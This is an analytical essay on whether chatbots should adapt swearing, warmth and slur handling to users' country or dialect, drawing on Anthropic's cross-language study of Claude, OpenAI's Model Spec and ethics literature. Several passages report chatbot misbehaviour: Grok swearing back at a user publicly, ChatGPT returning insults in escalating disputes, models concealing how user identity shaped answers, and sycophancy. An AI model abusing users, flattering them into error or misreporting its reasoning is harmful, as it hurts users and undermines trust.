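*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies that expressed different values, such as religious comfort or secular advice about healing for someone grieving. The researchers placed each person on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression. In all five countries, a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations. Knowing that a user was Brazilian or French would therefore leave much uncertainty about their values.

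Preferences about manners might differ more clearly by country than these preferences about values. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) examines something closer to manners. In one of its studies, 76.2% of participants said they would like AI to be more humanlike than the system they had just used. But when the researchers made a chatbot more humanlike, the effects on trust and engagement differed between groups of users.

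Developers who use preference data to learn about conduct norms also have to offer people replies that really differ. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models and found that their English replies matched only 41% of people's preferences, because nearly all of them leaned towards secular values and self-expression. When a model wrote four replies to the same message in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional one. Asking the model for four replies with diverse values raised that share to 60%.

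The result probably applies to manners too. If all four replies are equally polite, a rater in Glasgow who would enjoy a bit of swearing can't show it, and raters in Glasgow and Ohio will appear to want the same thing. Zhang and colleagues used their method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. Researchers could build a similar one for conduct by asking a model for replies that differ in bluntness, formality and swearing.

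## Deployed systems: what chatbots do now and what their developers' rules allow

Chatbots already vary their manner between users, sometimes without anyone having decided that they should. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, is warmer in Hindi than in English, and Anthropic isn't sure why. OpenAI has published detailed rules on when ChatGPT may change its manner, and these allow it to adapt much more to what users write than to where they live.

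### Claude in 20 languages

The finding about Claude comes from Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026). The researchers sampled 309,815 anonymized conversations in which people had given Claude a subjective task, such as advising on a job offer or a quarrel with a friend. The sample covered three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 languages that people use most with Claude, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each model in each language.

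Claude then labelled the conversations, marking which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, its replies had expressed. The researchers looked for values that tended to appear together and arranged them along four axes:

| Axis | At one end | At the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodating what the user wants | Guarding against risk and harm |
| Warmth or rigour | Positivity and care for the person | Accuracy and precision |
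| Depth or brevity | Explaining at length | Doing only what the user asked |
| Candour or execution | Drawing attention to uncertainty | Giving a polished, confident answer |

Claude might seem warmer in Hindi simply because Hindi speakers ask for comfort more often, so the researchers adjusted for each conversation's task and topic and for the values the user expressed.

After these adjustments, Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it tended to use polite and playful language and affirm people's ideas. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it tended to challenge assumptions, correct details and ask for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. It was most candid in Dutch, often admitting its own errors, and most focused on execution in Indonesian.

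The four axes capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values that remained after the adjustments, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. This figure measures how well the four axes summarize hundreds of values, not how much of the variation language explains. The share that language explains along these axes must be smaller.

On the axis from deference to caution, Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 towards deference. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation will be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models didn't differ. Few users would notice this difference in one conversation. Sonnet 4.6 also stood out for mirroring the user's tone and formality.

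Anthropic grouped conversations by language, not by region or dialect. It averaged English conversations from Leeds, Ohio and Lagos together, and did the same with Arabic conversations from Morocco and Saudi Arabia. The results therefore can't show whether Claude treats Britons differently from Americans, or whether it changes its manner for people who write in AAE. Anthropic mentions geographic region only as another factor that might matter and that it could study later. The study does suggest that Claude could be warmer to a bilingual person in Delhi when they write in Hindi than when they write in English, even if their own idea of good manners stays the same.

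Some of the difference may come from Sonnet 4.6, which assigned the labels and may not label every language consistently. Hindi, for instance, marks respect in its pronouns and verbs, so a labeller could mistake ordinary grammar for warmth. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but couldn't rule out some remaining bias.

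### Two readers of one business plan

Anthropic illustrates the language difference with two people who ask Claude for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian. They may get different impressions of how good the plan is.

The example is hypothetical, but it shows that warmth can affect the advice as well as the tone. Claude might point out the same flaws in both languages and only add more praise in Hindi, or it might point out fewer flaws in Hindi, which would give the Hindi speaker worse advice. Averages on an axis from warmth to rigour can't distinguish these cases, but researchers could do so by translating one flawed plan into both languages and counting the flaws Claude mentions in each.

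Anthropic says it did not deliberately choose this variation and suggests several possible causes. Claude has much more training data in some languages than in others, so training it to express consistent values may work better in languages with more data. The kind of text also differs between languages, and a lot of professional writing in one language's data may push Claude towards different values. Claude may also be following the conversational norms of each language, which some people would call good manners.

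Simple mirroring is a less likely explanation because the researchers adjusted for the values users expressed. They can't rule it out, though, since a list of values may miss things like emoji or a very formal greeting.

Anthropic doesn't know how much of the variation is desirable. Its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have, doesn't specify how those values should vary across languages. Anthropic also hasn't measured how the differences affect users or asked speakers of each language what they would prefer, so it is unclear whether the differences are a courtesy to Hindi speakers or give them worse service.

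### When a chatbot swears back

In March 2025, a user on the social network X asked Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, to list the user's "10 best mutuals" (accounts that follow each other). When Grok did not answer, the user complained and added a Hindi expletive. Grok then produced the list and also used a Hindi expletive. The exchange spread widely, and India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology said it was in contact with X to find out why the chatbot had used abusive language.

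Grok could mirror the user without inferring where they lived, because the message supplied both the language and the level of rudeness. The reply matched both accurately, and the user may well have enjoyed it. But the reply was public, and only this user had shown that they were comfortable with the word. Its other readers included the ministry's officials. Mirroring in a private conversation risks offending far fewer people.

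In 2026, researchers reported that ChatGPT returned insults in disputes that escalated. Escalation is a problem for any policy of matching the user. If an angry user makes each message slightly ruder than the last and the chatbot matches each one, it may be abusing the user after ten messages without ever having made a large jump. A chatbot has no friendship to save by backing down, as a person might, so its developer has to decide where the matching stops.

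Neither case shows how often this happens. One exchange went viral because it was unusual, and an escalating dispute is a hard test of a chatbot's restraint. But both show that mirroring can go wrong even when the chatbot reads the user's words correctly. Someone who writes "this fucking printer" may be happy with a reply that swears about the printer. A user who calls the chatbot "you fucking idiot" is angry, but that isn't evidence that they want to be insulted back. Safer mirroring would copy a user's informality and perhaps some of their swearing, but not insults aimed at the other party.

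### How OpenAI ranks instructions

OpenAI's rules also begin with the user's words, but they put limits on what those words can change. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave every rule and instruction one of five levels of authority:

| Level | What can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nothing | Ban on helping to build weapons of mass destruction |
| System | OpenAI, through a system message | Rules that depend on the user's age |
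| Developer | Root and system rules | A tutoring app's own ban on swearing |
| User | Explicit instructions from a user or developer, and anything higher | Truthfulness and objectivity, unless somebody asks for something else |
| Guideline | Explicit instructions or implicit cues, and anything higher | Avoiding swearing |

A model following these rules first collects every instruction that might apply. It discards those that conflict with instructions from a higher level and those that a later message at the same level has replaced, then follows the rest. If someone using the tutoring app in the table types "swear all you like", the model should still refuse to swear, because the app's developer outranks the user. Quoted text normally has no authority. If a user pastes in an email full of obscenities and asks for a summary, the email does not count as an instruction to write obscenely.

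At OpenAI's guideline level, a request for realistic pirate talk can allow swearing that the user never mentioned. OpenAI puts as many rules as possible at this level to avoid being paternalistic. Similarly, if a user asks to be roasted, OpenAI generally wants the model to put the request ahead of its policy against abuse, which has less authority than the user's request.

Both examples depend on a user request. The rules neither forbid nor direct a model to relax its manners when it infers that a user is Australian.

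This ranking doesn't easily cover the request for a joke about Sam. People who ask to be roasted have agreed to be insulted, but Sam hasn't. Authority levels determine whose instructions count, and Sam isn't in the conversation to give any. If the model protects Sam, it must do so by following a rule about other people's interests rather than by reading the user's preferences more accurately.

### Guessing, asking and stating an assumption

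When its models don't know enough about a user, OpenAI also advises them to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. Three of the examples it gives are useful for thinking about local norms.

When a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for Rochester, New York, and offer to help if the user meant a different Rochester. Asking which one first would waste the user's time.

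Several teams are called the Giants. When a user asks for the Giants' roster, OpenAI allows the model to give San Francisco's if its memory shows that the user supports that team. OpenAI counts the same answer as a violation if the model has no such evidence.

If a user asks what to say to "my nurse", the model shouldn't refer to the nurse as "her". The answer doesn't depend on the nurse's gender, so the model has no reason to guess it.

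The Rochester example suggests writing the joke in Sam's text and adding a sentence that states the assumption: the word is mild for many Americans but a slur to many people in Britain. A user who knows that Sam grew up in Manchester can then change the joke. The nurse example suggests not guessing that the user is American, since the one-sentence warning makes the guess unnecessary.

The harm from a mistake also depends on what the chatbot does with the text. The user can correct the wording of a draft, but not of a message that the chatbot, acting as an agent, has already sent to Sam. OpenAI calls for more care with irreversible actions, and one of its examples is a text meant for a spouse that goes to an ex.

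### What changed in the Model Spec in October 2026

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec three times since October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a December 2025 update that added principles for users aged 13 to 17, and an August 2026 update that mostly concerned teenagers, false premises and what models can do. The principles for teenagers show that OpenAI is willing to treat one group of users differently by default, but it does so because teenagers need protection, not because it has guessed which manners they prefer.

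The third revision, on 29 October 2026, was much larger. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover the situation. The revision reorganized the Model Spec around five values: being faithful to what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and showing care.

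Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists two changes that affect manners. OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance so that style adapts to what people prefer, and it added a default of following relevant social norms. OpenAI now defines care to include following such norms and considering the circumstances of the people a model's actions affect. This gives Sam some protection that the ranking of instructions did not.

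The new default does not specify whose norms are relevant. For Sam's text, they could be the user's, Sam's, or those of the place where either of them lives. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, and that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it struck.

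In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new edition with the old one and finds the hierarchy basically unchanged, with guidelines that context can still override. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI removed instructions such as "love humanity" and "be curious" as though they were matters of style, arguing that they describe a character and that losing them is more serious than losing a rule about tone. With fewer written rules on manner, a model's default tone may depend more on its training, which is harder for outsiders to inspect.

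A new section on context deals with the kind of evidence that a chatbot would use to infer a person's norms. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) summarizes its principles, several of which apply to manners:

- A model should keep what a user has said apart from what it has inferred, and an inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction at the same level or above.
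- It shouldn't use information merely because it has it. The information may be out of date or misleading, or wrong for the audience.
- It shouldn't turn a request made once into a lasting preference. Someone who asks for a filthy limerick on Friday hasn't asked for swearing on Monday.
- If a user asks how context affected an answer, the model should explain fully and accurately.

The section also requires models to share information only in settings where it belongs. In OpenAI's example, a user who has told the model that she is pregnant later asks it to write a message to colleagues, and the message must not reveal the pregnancy. The same reasoning applies to tone. A user who swears when talking to ChatGPT probably doesn't want swearing in an email to a customer, because the customer's expectations matter more there.

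Mowshowitz reads the guidance as telling the model to work context into its replies silently or naturally where it can. That is sensible for a user's preferred spelling but riskier for manners. If ChatGPT wrongly guessed that an American user was British and silently replaced "spaz" with "klutz", the user might never find out why. The guidance does tell the model to state its assumption or ask when a matter is unclear or sensitive, but the model's explanation may not be honest. Researchers have found chatbots obscuring how much a user's identity shaped their recommendations.

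OpenAI's models don't always follow these rules. Training can lag behind a new edition of the rules, and OpenAI acknowledges that no training covers every situation. Gaps are likely in conduct norms because they involve many rare cases like "spaz".

In January 2026, OpenAI changed the default personality of ChatGPT's GPT-5.2 Instant model to make it more conversational and better at adapting its tone to the context. Users can still set the tone themselves by choosing a different style in the settings menu or adjusting traits such as warmth and emoji use.

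### What may change from country to country

OpenAI wants ChatGPT to fit the countries where people use it. Its OpenAI for Countries programme works with governments that can't build a leading model themselves and want more than a translated one. OpenAI describes the goal as AI that speaks with local accents, respects local laws and reflects cultural norms and values.

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI promised that localization in ChatGPT and its other consumer products would never override a principle above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. Mowshowitz found the list of fundamental commitments containing this limit unchanged in October 2026, so the limit appears to still apply.

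In practice, a user's country can change roughly the same aspects of a chatbot's behavior as a contextual cue can. OpenAI could let ChatGPT say "bloody" more freely in Australia, because avoiding swearing is only a guideline. It could not make ChatGPT less truthful there, because its February 2026 statement allows localization to change tone but not facts. In March, OpenAI added that it would never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT.

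Anthropic's business-plan example suggests that this boundary will be hard to maintain. A developer who asked for a warmer tone in one country might also get fewer corrections, even if no one had decided to change the facts. To check for this, OpenAI would have to compare the content of the local and standard versions' answers as well as their politeness.

The exception for legal compliance could be large, because a government can use the law to enforce rules about language that custom could not. As a safeguard, OpenAI promises that when the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT will state in each affected reply what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. ChatGPT must also identify anything added to a reply. This is easy to do for a missing paragraph but harder for a change of tone, which runs through the whole reply. These rules don't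 settle the ethical question of whether a government should have any say over a chatbot's manners.

OpenAI encourages but does not require companies that build their own products on its models to follow this limit, though its usage policies still apply. A company in any country could therefore adapt an OpenAI model to local norms more than OpenAI allows itself to in ChatGPT.

OpenAI's announced pilot for students in Estonia uses local curricula and teaching methods. This changes what ChatGPT teaches and how, which is different from changing its rules about swearing or teasing. The reported plans for the United Arab Emirates, which cover dialect, culture and law, come closer to adjusting conduct norms. OpenAI says it is exploring pilots with other countries but hasn't named them.

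### Rules at Anthropic and Microsoft

Anthropic's rules on crude language depend on what the user says. Its constitution lets users ask Claude for crude language or harsh, blunt feedback, which Claude doesn't give by default. In system prompts published in 2025, Anthropic told Claude not to curse unless the user asked for it or cursed a lot, and even then to curse sparingly.

Under that instruction, Claude would not have sworn in reply to a single Hindi expletive from a frustrated user. If a user swore in every message, Claude might have sworn occasionally, but always less than the user did. This limit on mirroring makes escalation less likely. The instruction applies in the same way to users in Glasgow, Atlanta and Delhi.

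The instruction doesn't remove regional differences altogether, because Claude still has to decide what counts as cursing. A speaker of African American English who writes "his ass" several times may not think of it as cursing. If Claude took the phrase as permission to swear, it would be following the instruction but misreading the dialect.

Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's approach as principles and rules for action, and Anthropic's as an attempt to give Claude a good character. Rules make it easier to predict which behavior a request will enable. A model with good judgment might better handle a word the rules don't list, but its developer would find it harder to know in advance whether it treats people in two countries alike.

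A product could follow Microsoft's guideline on matching social norms by being more formal in one country than another, even before the user has typed anything. The guideline doesn't cover what to do when a user's own messages suggest a different norm, or when several norms apply to the same person.

Another guideline in the same Microsoft set is that a system's language and behaviour should not reinforce unfair stereotypes. Designers can follow both guidelines fairly easily when a user asks for formal language, but it is much harder when the only evidence is a dialect, because they have to assume something about a group before knowing anything about the person.

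## Ethical and theoretical arguments for and against adapting

Philosophers and AI researchers have written about why local manners matter and what is wrong with judging people by their group. Most arguments for adapting to users do not depend on guessing which group a user belongs to.

### Respect takes a local form

People show respect largely through conventions, which differ from place to place. A German speaker addressing one person has to choose between the formal "Sie" and the familiar "du". Neither is neutral, and "du" can be friendly in one office and insolent in another. Someone who used "du" with everybody would treat people identically but not with equal respect.

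Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that what counts as appropriate depends on the situation, the roles of the people involved and their culture, and that communities maintain their norms through approval and disapproval. Many norms are arbitrary, in that another rule would have worked as well. But the researchers, following the political philosopher Michael Walzer, argue that people feel breaches of purely local custom as strongly as breaches of rules that other cultures share. A developer therefore can't excuse a chatbot's rudeness by saying that it broke only a convention.

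Leibo and colleagues think that a single standard for every app and community would produce a "lowest common denominator" model that pleases nobody. A developer who refuses to localize a model also still spreads the norms of some particular group. Leibo and colleagues complain that chatbots too often talk like a company's customer service staff, a manner that is itself a custom of particular workplaces. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), a paper on the risks and benefits of tailoring language models to their users, gives the example of WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that put Western and American customs first when researchers asked it what a wedding looks like.

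No default is neutral, but some are worse than others. People often forgive a foreigner who uses first names too soon. A chatbot that treats everyone alike is also predictable, so users can learn its manners and complain about them publicly, which is much harder when the manners depend on a hidden guess about the user. Local custom can also be unjust. Leibo and colleagues cite research showing that women are more likely than men to volunteer for thankless tasks at work, and that coworkers ask them to more often. A chatbot that followed this custom might include an offer to help with the minutes when it drafts a woman's email but not a man's.

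Leibo and colleagues would rely mainly on the setting a user chooses, rather than on guesses about the user. They imagine a phone with two icons, "Tech Support" and "Comedy Writing Assistant", that open the same model. Someone who taps the comedy icon has accepted a setting in which jokes are normal. Communities could also run their own versions, and people would join the ones they liked. This gives the chatbot context without classifying anyone, although they acknowledge that people may find it hard to leave a community where they have friends. It wouldn't settle the request for a joke about Sam, because a British user of the comedy app might still mind the word "spaz" and Sam didn't choose the app.

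### Judging someone by a group

A chatbot might recognize African American English (AAE) in a user's request for help with an email and for that reason stop commenting on the word "ass". Even if the change suits the user, it may seem insulting because the chatbot treated them as an example of a group when they wanted help with their writing.

In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson (2020) examines the US Supreme Court's view that a government fails to treat people as individuals when it classifies them by race. Eidelson argues that individuality matters morally because people can autonomously shape their own lives. Treating someone as an individual means taking due account of the choices by which they have defined themselves, and doesn't require ignoring their race. An informed prediction about someone is compatible with respect if it is suitably humble, and where racial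 bias is common, judging a person's achievements fairly may require taking race into account. Eidelson had already argued in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) that this kind of respect doesn't rule out generalizing.

By this standard, a chatbot may use dialect as weak evidence if the user's own choices count for more. It would fail if it kept swearing after the user had written "keep it clean", or if it used AAE with someone who speaks the dialect at home but has chosen to write to the chatbot in standard English.

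Eidelson also considers whether social conventions make racial distinctions disrespectful even when no deeper wrong is involved. If many Black Americans would take a guess about their race as an insult, a developer has a reason not to make one. The idea that respect depends on convention therefore supports restraint as well as adapting.

Basu, in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, goes further and argues that a belief can wrong someone even if the evidence supports it. In the main example, Spencer, a restaurant worker, cites research showing that Black diners tip less on average and expects a Black diner to tip badly. Basu grants that Spencer has the statistics right and bears no ill will, but maintains that he still wrongs the diner. Basu's *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other* opens with one guest at a conference dinner briefly mistaking another for a waiter, and it's easy to see why that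 would sting.

One reply is that Spencer wrongs nobody until he acts, for example by giving the diner worse service. Another is that people can't choose their beliefs, so they can't owe anyone different ones. Neither reply helps a developer much, because a chatbot acts on its guess as soon as it changes its response, whether or not it has beliefs. And although models detect dialect without instructions, a developer can choose whether to base a policy on it.

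A better reply is that some assumptions are much less demeaning than others. Basu leaves open which beliefs about a group do wrong to its members. Assuming that someone in Leeds may dislike "spaz" implies nothing bad about them, but assuming that an AAE speaker won't mind obscenity comes close to an old stereotype. The objection is therefore much stronger against inferring dialect than against inferring country.

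### Minorities within a region

Following local norms usually means following the local majority. Suppose two countries have 100 users each, and 70 users in one country want blunt feedback, compared with 30 in the other. A single global style would suit 100 of the 200 users. Separate national styles would suit 140, which is a strong argument for localizing, but they would fail the other 60. If 55 users in one country and 45 in the other wanted blunt feedback, national styles would suit only 110. Judging by the rating studies, the differences between most countries in general strictness about offence are closer to this narrower split.

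Majority rule is particularly unsuitable for decisions about slurs. People with cerebral palsy are a small minority in every country, so they would be outnumbered wherever a developer drew the boundaries. If most Americans consider "spaz" harmless, an American setting based on that majority would override the views of the people the word targets. Leibo and colleagues think it is critical to involve the relevant communities in decisions about slurs.

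They also point out that a society can tolerate an odd individual fairly easily, but large groups find it much harder to tolerate smaller groups they consider unacceptable. Personalization doesn't solve that problem. A gay man in a conservative country could set his chatbot to use "queer" affectionately, but this wouldn't change how his neighbours' chatbots talked about him.

Supporters of localization can answer that a global default also overrides minorities, and may do so on behalf of people who live much further away. That is a good reason to let individuals change any default, local or global. But changing a default takes effort, and *Personalisation within bounds* warns that this burden could fall on minority communities, whom the default suits least.

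### Who may define local norms

A government could claim to speak for local values. Leibo and colleagues imagine a law requiring language models to teach people to be more polite and to rebuke them for rudeness. This seems "relatively dystopian" to them, though they acknowledge that people in some other societies might see it less negatively. They also cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that democratic governments may legitimately try to change norms, as in campaigns against smoking, but only if nobody loses as a result. Compulsory politeness lessons would not meet that condition, because people who didn't want them would lose out.

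Rules about manner can also restrict what people say. If a government required chatbots to speak respectfully of the president, officials could use the rule to stop a chatbot from saying that the president lied. Leibo and colleagues note that norms of appropriateness can suppress political discussion that would reveal how unpopular an authoritarian regime is. A company's promise to localize only its chatbot's tone gives limited protection, because the government would be regulating tone.

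Somebody has to set a chatbot's default norms, and an elected government may have a better claim to do so than a foreign company. Regulators such as Ofcom already set standards for broadcast language and survey the public about it. But governments have less reason to intervene in chatbot conversations, which are usually private and with one person, than in broadcasts, which reach a large audience that may include children.

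Leibo and colleagues would divide authority over chatbot norms. Users would adjust their own chatbots within limits, communities and app makers would set norms for their own settings, model developers would provide the common base, and governments would regulate overall standards. The researchers also suggest disclosing any norms that designers deliberately build in. Under this arrangement, a government's view of local manners would ideally be a default that users could change. If a chatbot applied that view automatically to everyone with a local network address, people who disagreed with it could not easily opt out.

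### Equal candour

In the business-plan example, a reader who gets a warmer reply might be less aware of the plan's flaws than one who gets a blunter reply. But indirect criticism isn't necessarily less honest. Someone used to it may understand "you might look at the spring figures again" as a serious warning, and may stop reading a blunt reply before reaching the useful part. To check whether a chatbot is equally candid with two groups, researchers should compare the wording of its replies and also ask readers in both groups to name the plan's biggest problem.

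This defence of indirectness works only if the user knows the custom. If the chatbot infers the wrong culture, the user could easily mistake a gentle warning for approval. When a correction matters, the safest policy is to state it plainly to everyone and adapt only the sentences around it.

### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment is the aim of building AI that serves people with differing values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of it. All three can be applied to Sam's text without the chatbot having to infer the user's group.

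Under Overton pluralism, a model should present every reasonable answer to a question, including any that a significant part of the population would accept. It could offer the user one joke with "spaz" and another with "klutz", and explain that many British readers consider "spaz" a slur. The reasonable answers depend on the question, so the reply can be the same in Ohio and Leeds.

Someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen range can create false balance. Presenting several views also makes responses longer, and few people want a survey of opinion when they ask for a joke. But a single model can take this approach. An earlier system combined the output of several community-specific models, whereas *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present a range of views.

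A steerable model takes a question and an attribute, such as a culture or a value, and gives an answer that faithfully reflects the attribute. The user could supply the attribute by writing, "Sam's from Leeds, so avoid anything that would offend people there." *Whose Alignment?* (2026) describes steerable pluralism as adopting a perspective "when directed". A developer could instead set the attribute by guessing the user's group, but the definition doesn't require this. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes both cultural alignment and personalization as steerable pluralism. That makes sense technically, but it can obscure the difference between doing what a user asks and assuming what someone from the user's country would ask for.

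Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes can hide differences among the people they describe. "British" covers both people who find "spaz" appalling and the Londoner who remembered it as harmless. A model can also follow an attribute superficially. In one area that *Whose Alignment?* tested, models made similarly accurate decisions but differed greatly in how well they followed the intended decision process. Similarly, a chatbot told that Sam is British might remove "spaz" but still compare Sam to a disabled person using different words.

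A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 70% of that population would use "spaz" in the text and 30% would avoid it, the model should use it 70% of the time. This is useful for simulating a survey, but it makes the model's conduct inconsistent, since the same user might get the word one day and a warning about it the next. Sorensen and colleagues point out that common answers would dominate even when they were harmful, and that it isn't clear which population a general chatbot should represent. Whichever population the developer chose, the model could match that population for every user.

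Leibo and colleagues criticize this literature for focusing on how one model can represent many views. They think the problem becomes much less serious if people can choose among many AI systems under different authorities. But someone who uses one general chatbot for work emails, homework and jokes would still need it to handle different norms.

### When a chatbot may act on a guess

*Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) begins with the question "What color is a football?" The spelling "color" suggests an American, whose football is brown. A user who writes "colour" probably means a soccer ball, which is traditionally black and white. In the paper, implicit personalization means that a model infers a user's background from such cues and tailors its answer accordingly. Without it, the model could mention both balls.

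To decide whether implicit personalization is acceptable in a particular case, they suggest asking questions based on three schools of moral philosophy:

- Consequentialism: Does the tailored answer do more good than the general one, for whom and over what period?
- Deontology: Does using the person's background break a law, such as one on privacy or discrimination?
- Contractualism: Would people accept the practice after a public discussion, and have users been told about it and asked for consent?

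Jin and colleagues consider it good to adapt answers to American or British culture, but wrong to write worse essays for students who use African American English or are learning English. They reach a mixed verdict on telling users what they want to hear, because it may please them but spreads misinformation. When a user stated a false belief, GPT-4's accuracy on later questions fell by about seven percentage points.

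Cultural adaptation can pass all three tests for the football question and still fail them for slurs. The football question is an easy case because a mistake affects only the user, who will probably notice it. A mistake about "spaz" could hurt Sam, and the user might never find out why he stopped replying. Guessing a user's country is unlikely to break the law, but guessing whether they use AAE could conflict with European rules on data that reveal ethnic origin. Few users have knowingly agreed to let a chatbot infer their manners from their spelling.

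When Jin and colleagues wrote their paper, researchers couldn't reliably find and change a model's internal guess about the user, so the team rewrote the prompts instead. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses that problem. A reliable method would be valuable because developers might then be able to let dialect affect a chatbot's reaction to "ass" but not its career advice.

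*Personalisation within bounds* proposes limits on all personalization. The company that provides the model would block content that is very likely to be illegal, such as threats of violence. That company, or one building an app on the model, could add its own restrictions, and users would decide the rest. They could choose a rude or sarcastic chatbot but not lift a ban on hate speech. Slurs such as "spaz" are hard to classify under this scheme because the user may consider the word a matter of tone while someone else considers it hate speech.

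The paper leaves the final choice to users. It classes assumptions based on demographics or geography as profiling because they categorize people without their consent. It also mentions with approval a rule for an earlier chatbot, Sparrow: "do not make assumptions about the user". No chatbot could follow this rule literally, since even choosing which language to reply in involves an assumption, so developers need some way to decide which assumptions are safe enough.

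### How confident a chatbot should be

A little decision theory gives a rough answer. Let *p* be the probability that the user holds a certain norm. Adapting to the norm brings a benefit *B* if the user holds it and a cost *C* if the user doesn't, both compared with keeping the default. On average, adapting gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is worthwhile when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

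In the earlier illustration, a system that identified a user's region correctly 85% of the time could be only 61% confident that the user held the local norm. Whether that is enough depends on the stakes:

| Cost of a wrong guess | Confidence needed | Adapt at 61%? |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the benefit | 9% | Yes |
| Equal to the benefit | 50% | Yes |
| Four times the benefit | 80% | No |

At 61%, adapting breaks even when the cost (*C*) is about 1.6 times the benefit (*B*). Nobody has measured either for conduct norms, but researchers could estimate them, for instance by asking people how many unnecessary warnings they would accept to avoid sending one slur by mistake.

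A chatbot needs more confidence in its guess about a user's region to relax its norms than to make them stricter. If it writes "spaz" without comment for an apparent American, it spares the user one sentence of explanation, but a wrong guess could hurt someone, so the required confidence is high. If it adds a sentence about the British meaning, a wrong guess wastes a few seconds of reading, so a confidence of 9% or less might be enough. At a threshold that low, the chatbot could reasonably give the warning to nearly everyone without guessing where they live.

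A guess about a user's region is useful only if it would change whether the chatbot adapts. Suppose users whom the system places in a region have a 61% chance of holding the local norm, and everyone else has a 40% chance. If adapting is justified only above an 80% chance, the chatbot should adapt for neither group, and if that threshold is 30%, it should adapt for both. The guess matters only when the threshold falls between 40% and 61%, which means that the harm from adapting wrongly is between about 0.7 and 1.6 times the benefit of adapting correctly. Better knowledge of local norms would widen that range, but for many norms a single policy would do just as well.

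### Asking and mirroring as cheaper evidence

A chatbot with weak evidence can ask the user before adapting. Asking interrupts the user, which counts as a loss of *a*. If the user answers accurately, the chatbot adapts only when it should, which gives an average gain of *pB* − *a*. Asking is therefore better than keeping the default when *a* is less than *pB*, and better than adapting immediately when *a* is less than (1 − *p*)*C*.

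Suppose the benefit is 10 points and the chatbot is 61% confident. If a mistake loses 10 points, asking is the best choice as long as the interruption subtracts less than about 3.9 points. If a mistake loses 40 points, that limit rises to about 6.1. Asking whether Sam would mind "spaz" could easily be worthwhile, but asking about every "bloody" would not. The chatbot can also save an answer and reuse it across many conversations, so that it interrupts the user only once, provided that the user can change the answer.

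Leibo and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Peter Railton to show how uncertainty about what is polite can make people miss opportunities. Martha, stranded overnight in Dallas, phones an old college friend without hesitation and spends a happy evening with her. If she had been stranded in Tokyo, she would have been reluctant to call a Japanese friend because she wouldn't know whether a sudden call was polite, though the friend might have been delighted. A cautious default therefore has drawbacks too, but a chatbot can usually ask its user, whereas Martha has no easy way to find out what her friend would think.

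Mirroring uses evidence the user has already provided. Suppose 30% of people who are comfortable with mild swearing swear in their first few messages to a chatbot, compared with 5% of people who dislike it. If a regional guess makes the chatbot 61% confident that a user is comfortable with swearing, and the user then swears, its confidence should rise to about 90%. Without the regional guess, it would start at 50% and rise to about 86%. Both figures exceed the 80% threshold, so the user's own words make the regional guess largely unnecessary.

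These percentages are invented, and real users' preferences will be harder to infer. The participant who swore but disliked the swearing robot shows that people who are comfortable with a word don't always want to hear it from a machine. A user's swearing is good evidence that they won't want a lecture about swearing, but weaker evidence about how the chatbot should talk. Some remarks are also acceptable only from one particular person. Leibo and colleagues describe someone who jokes critically about their own father and is then offended when a friend agrees too heartily. A chatbot that mirrored the joke could make the same mistake.

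### Readers who are not in the conversation

The benefits and harms discussed so far are only the user's, but other people often read what a chatbot writes. Leibo and colleagues argue that when a personalized AI deals with people other than its owner, the group's norms determine what is appropriate, whatever the owner has chosen. Kempt and colleagues similarly argue that designers should base safety restrictions on the foreseeable audience as well as the intended one.

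A reader's interests can be added to the rule. If there is a probability *q* that a reader will object, at a cost *H*, adapting is worthwhile only when

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* − *qH* > 0.

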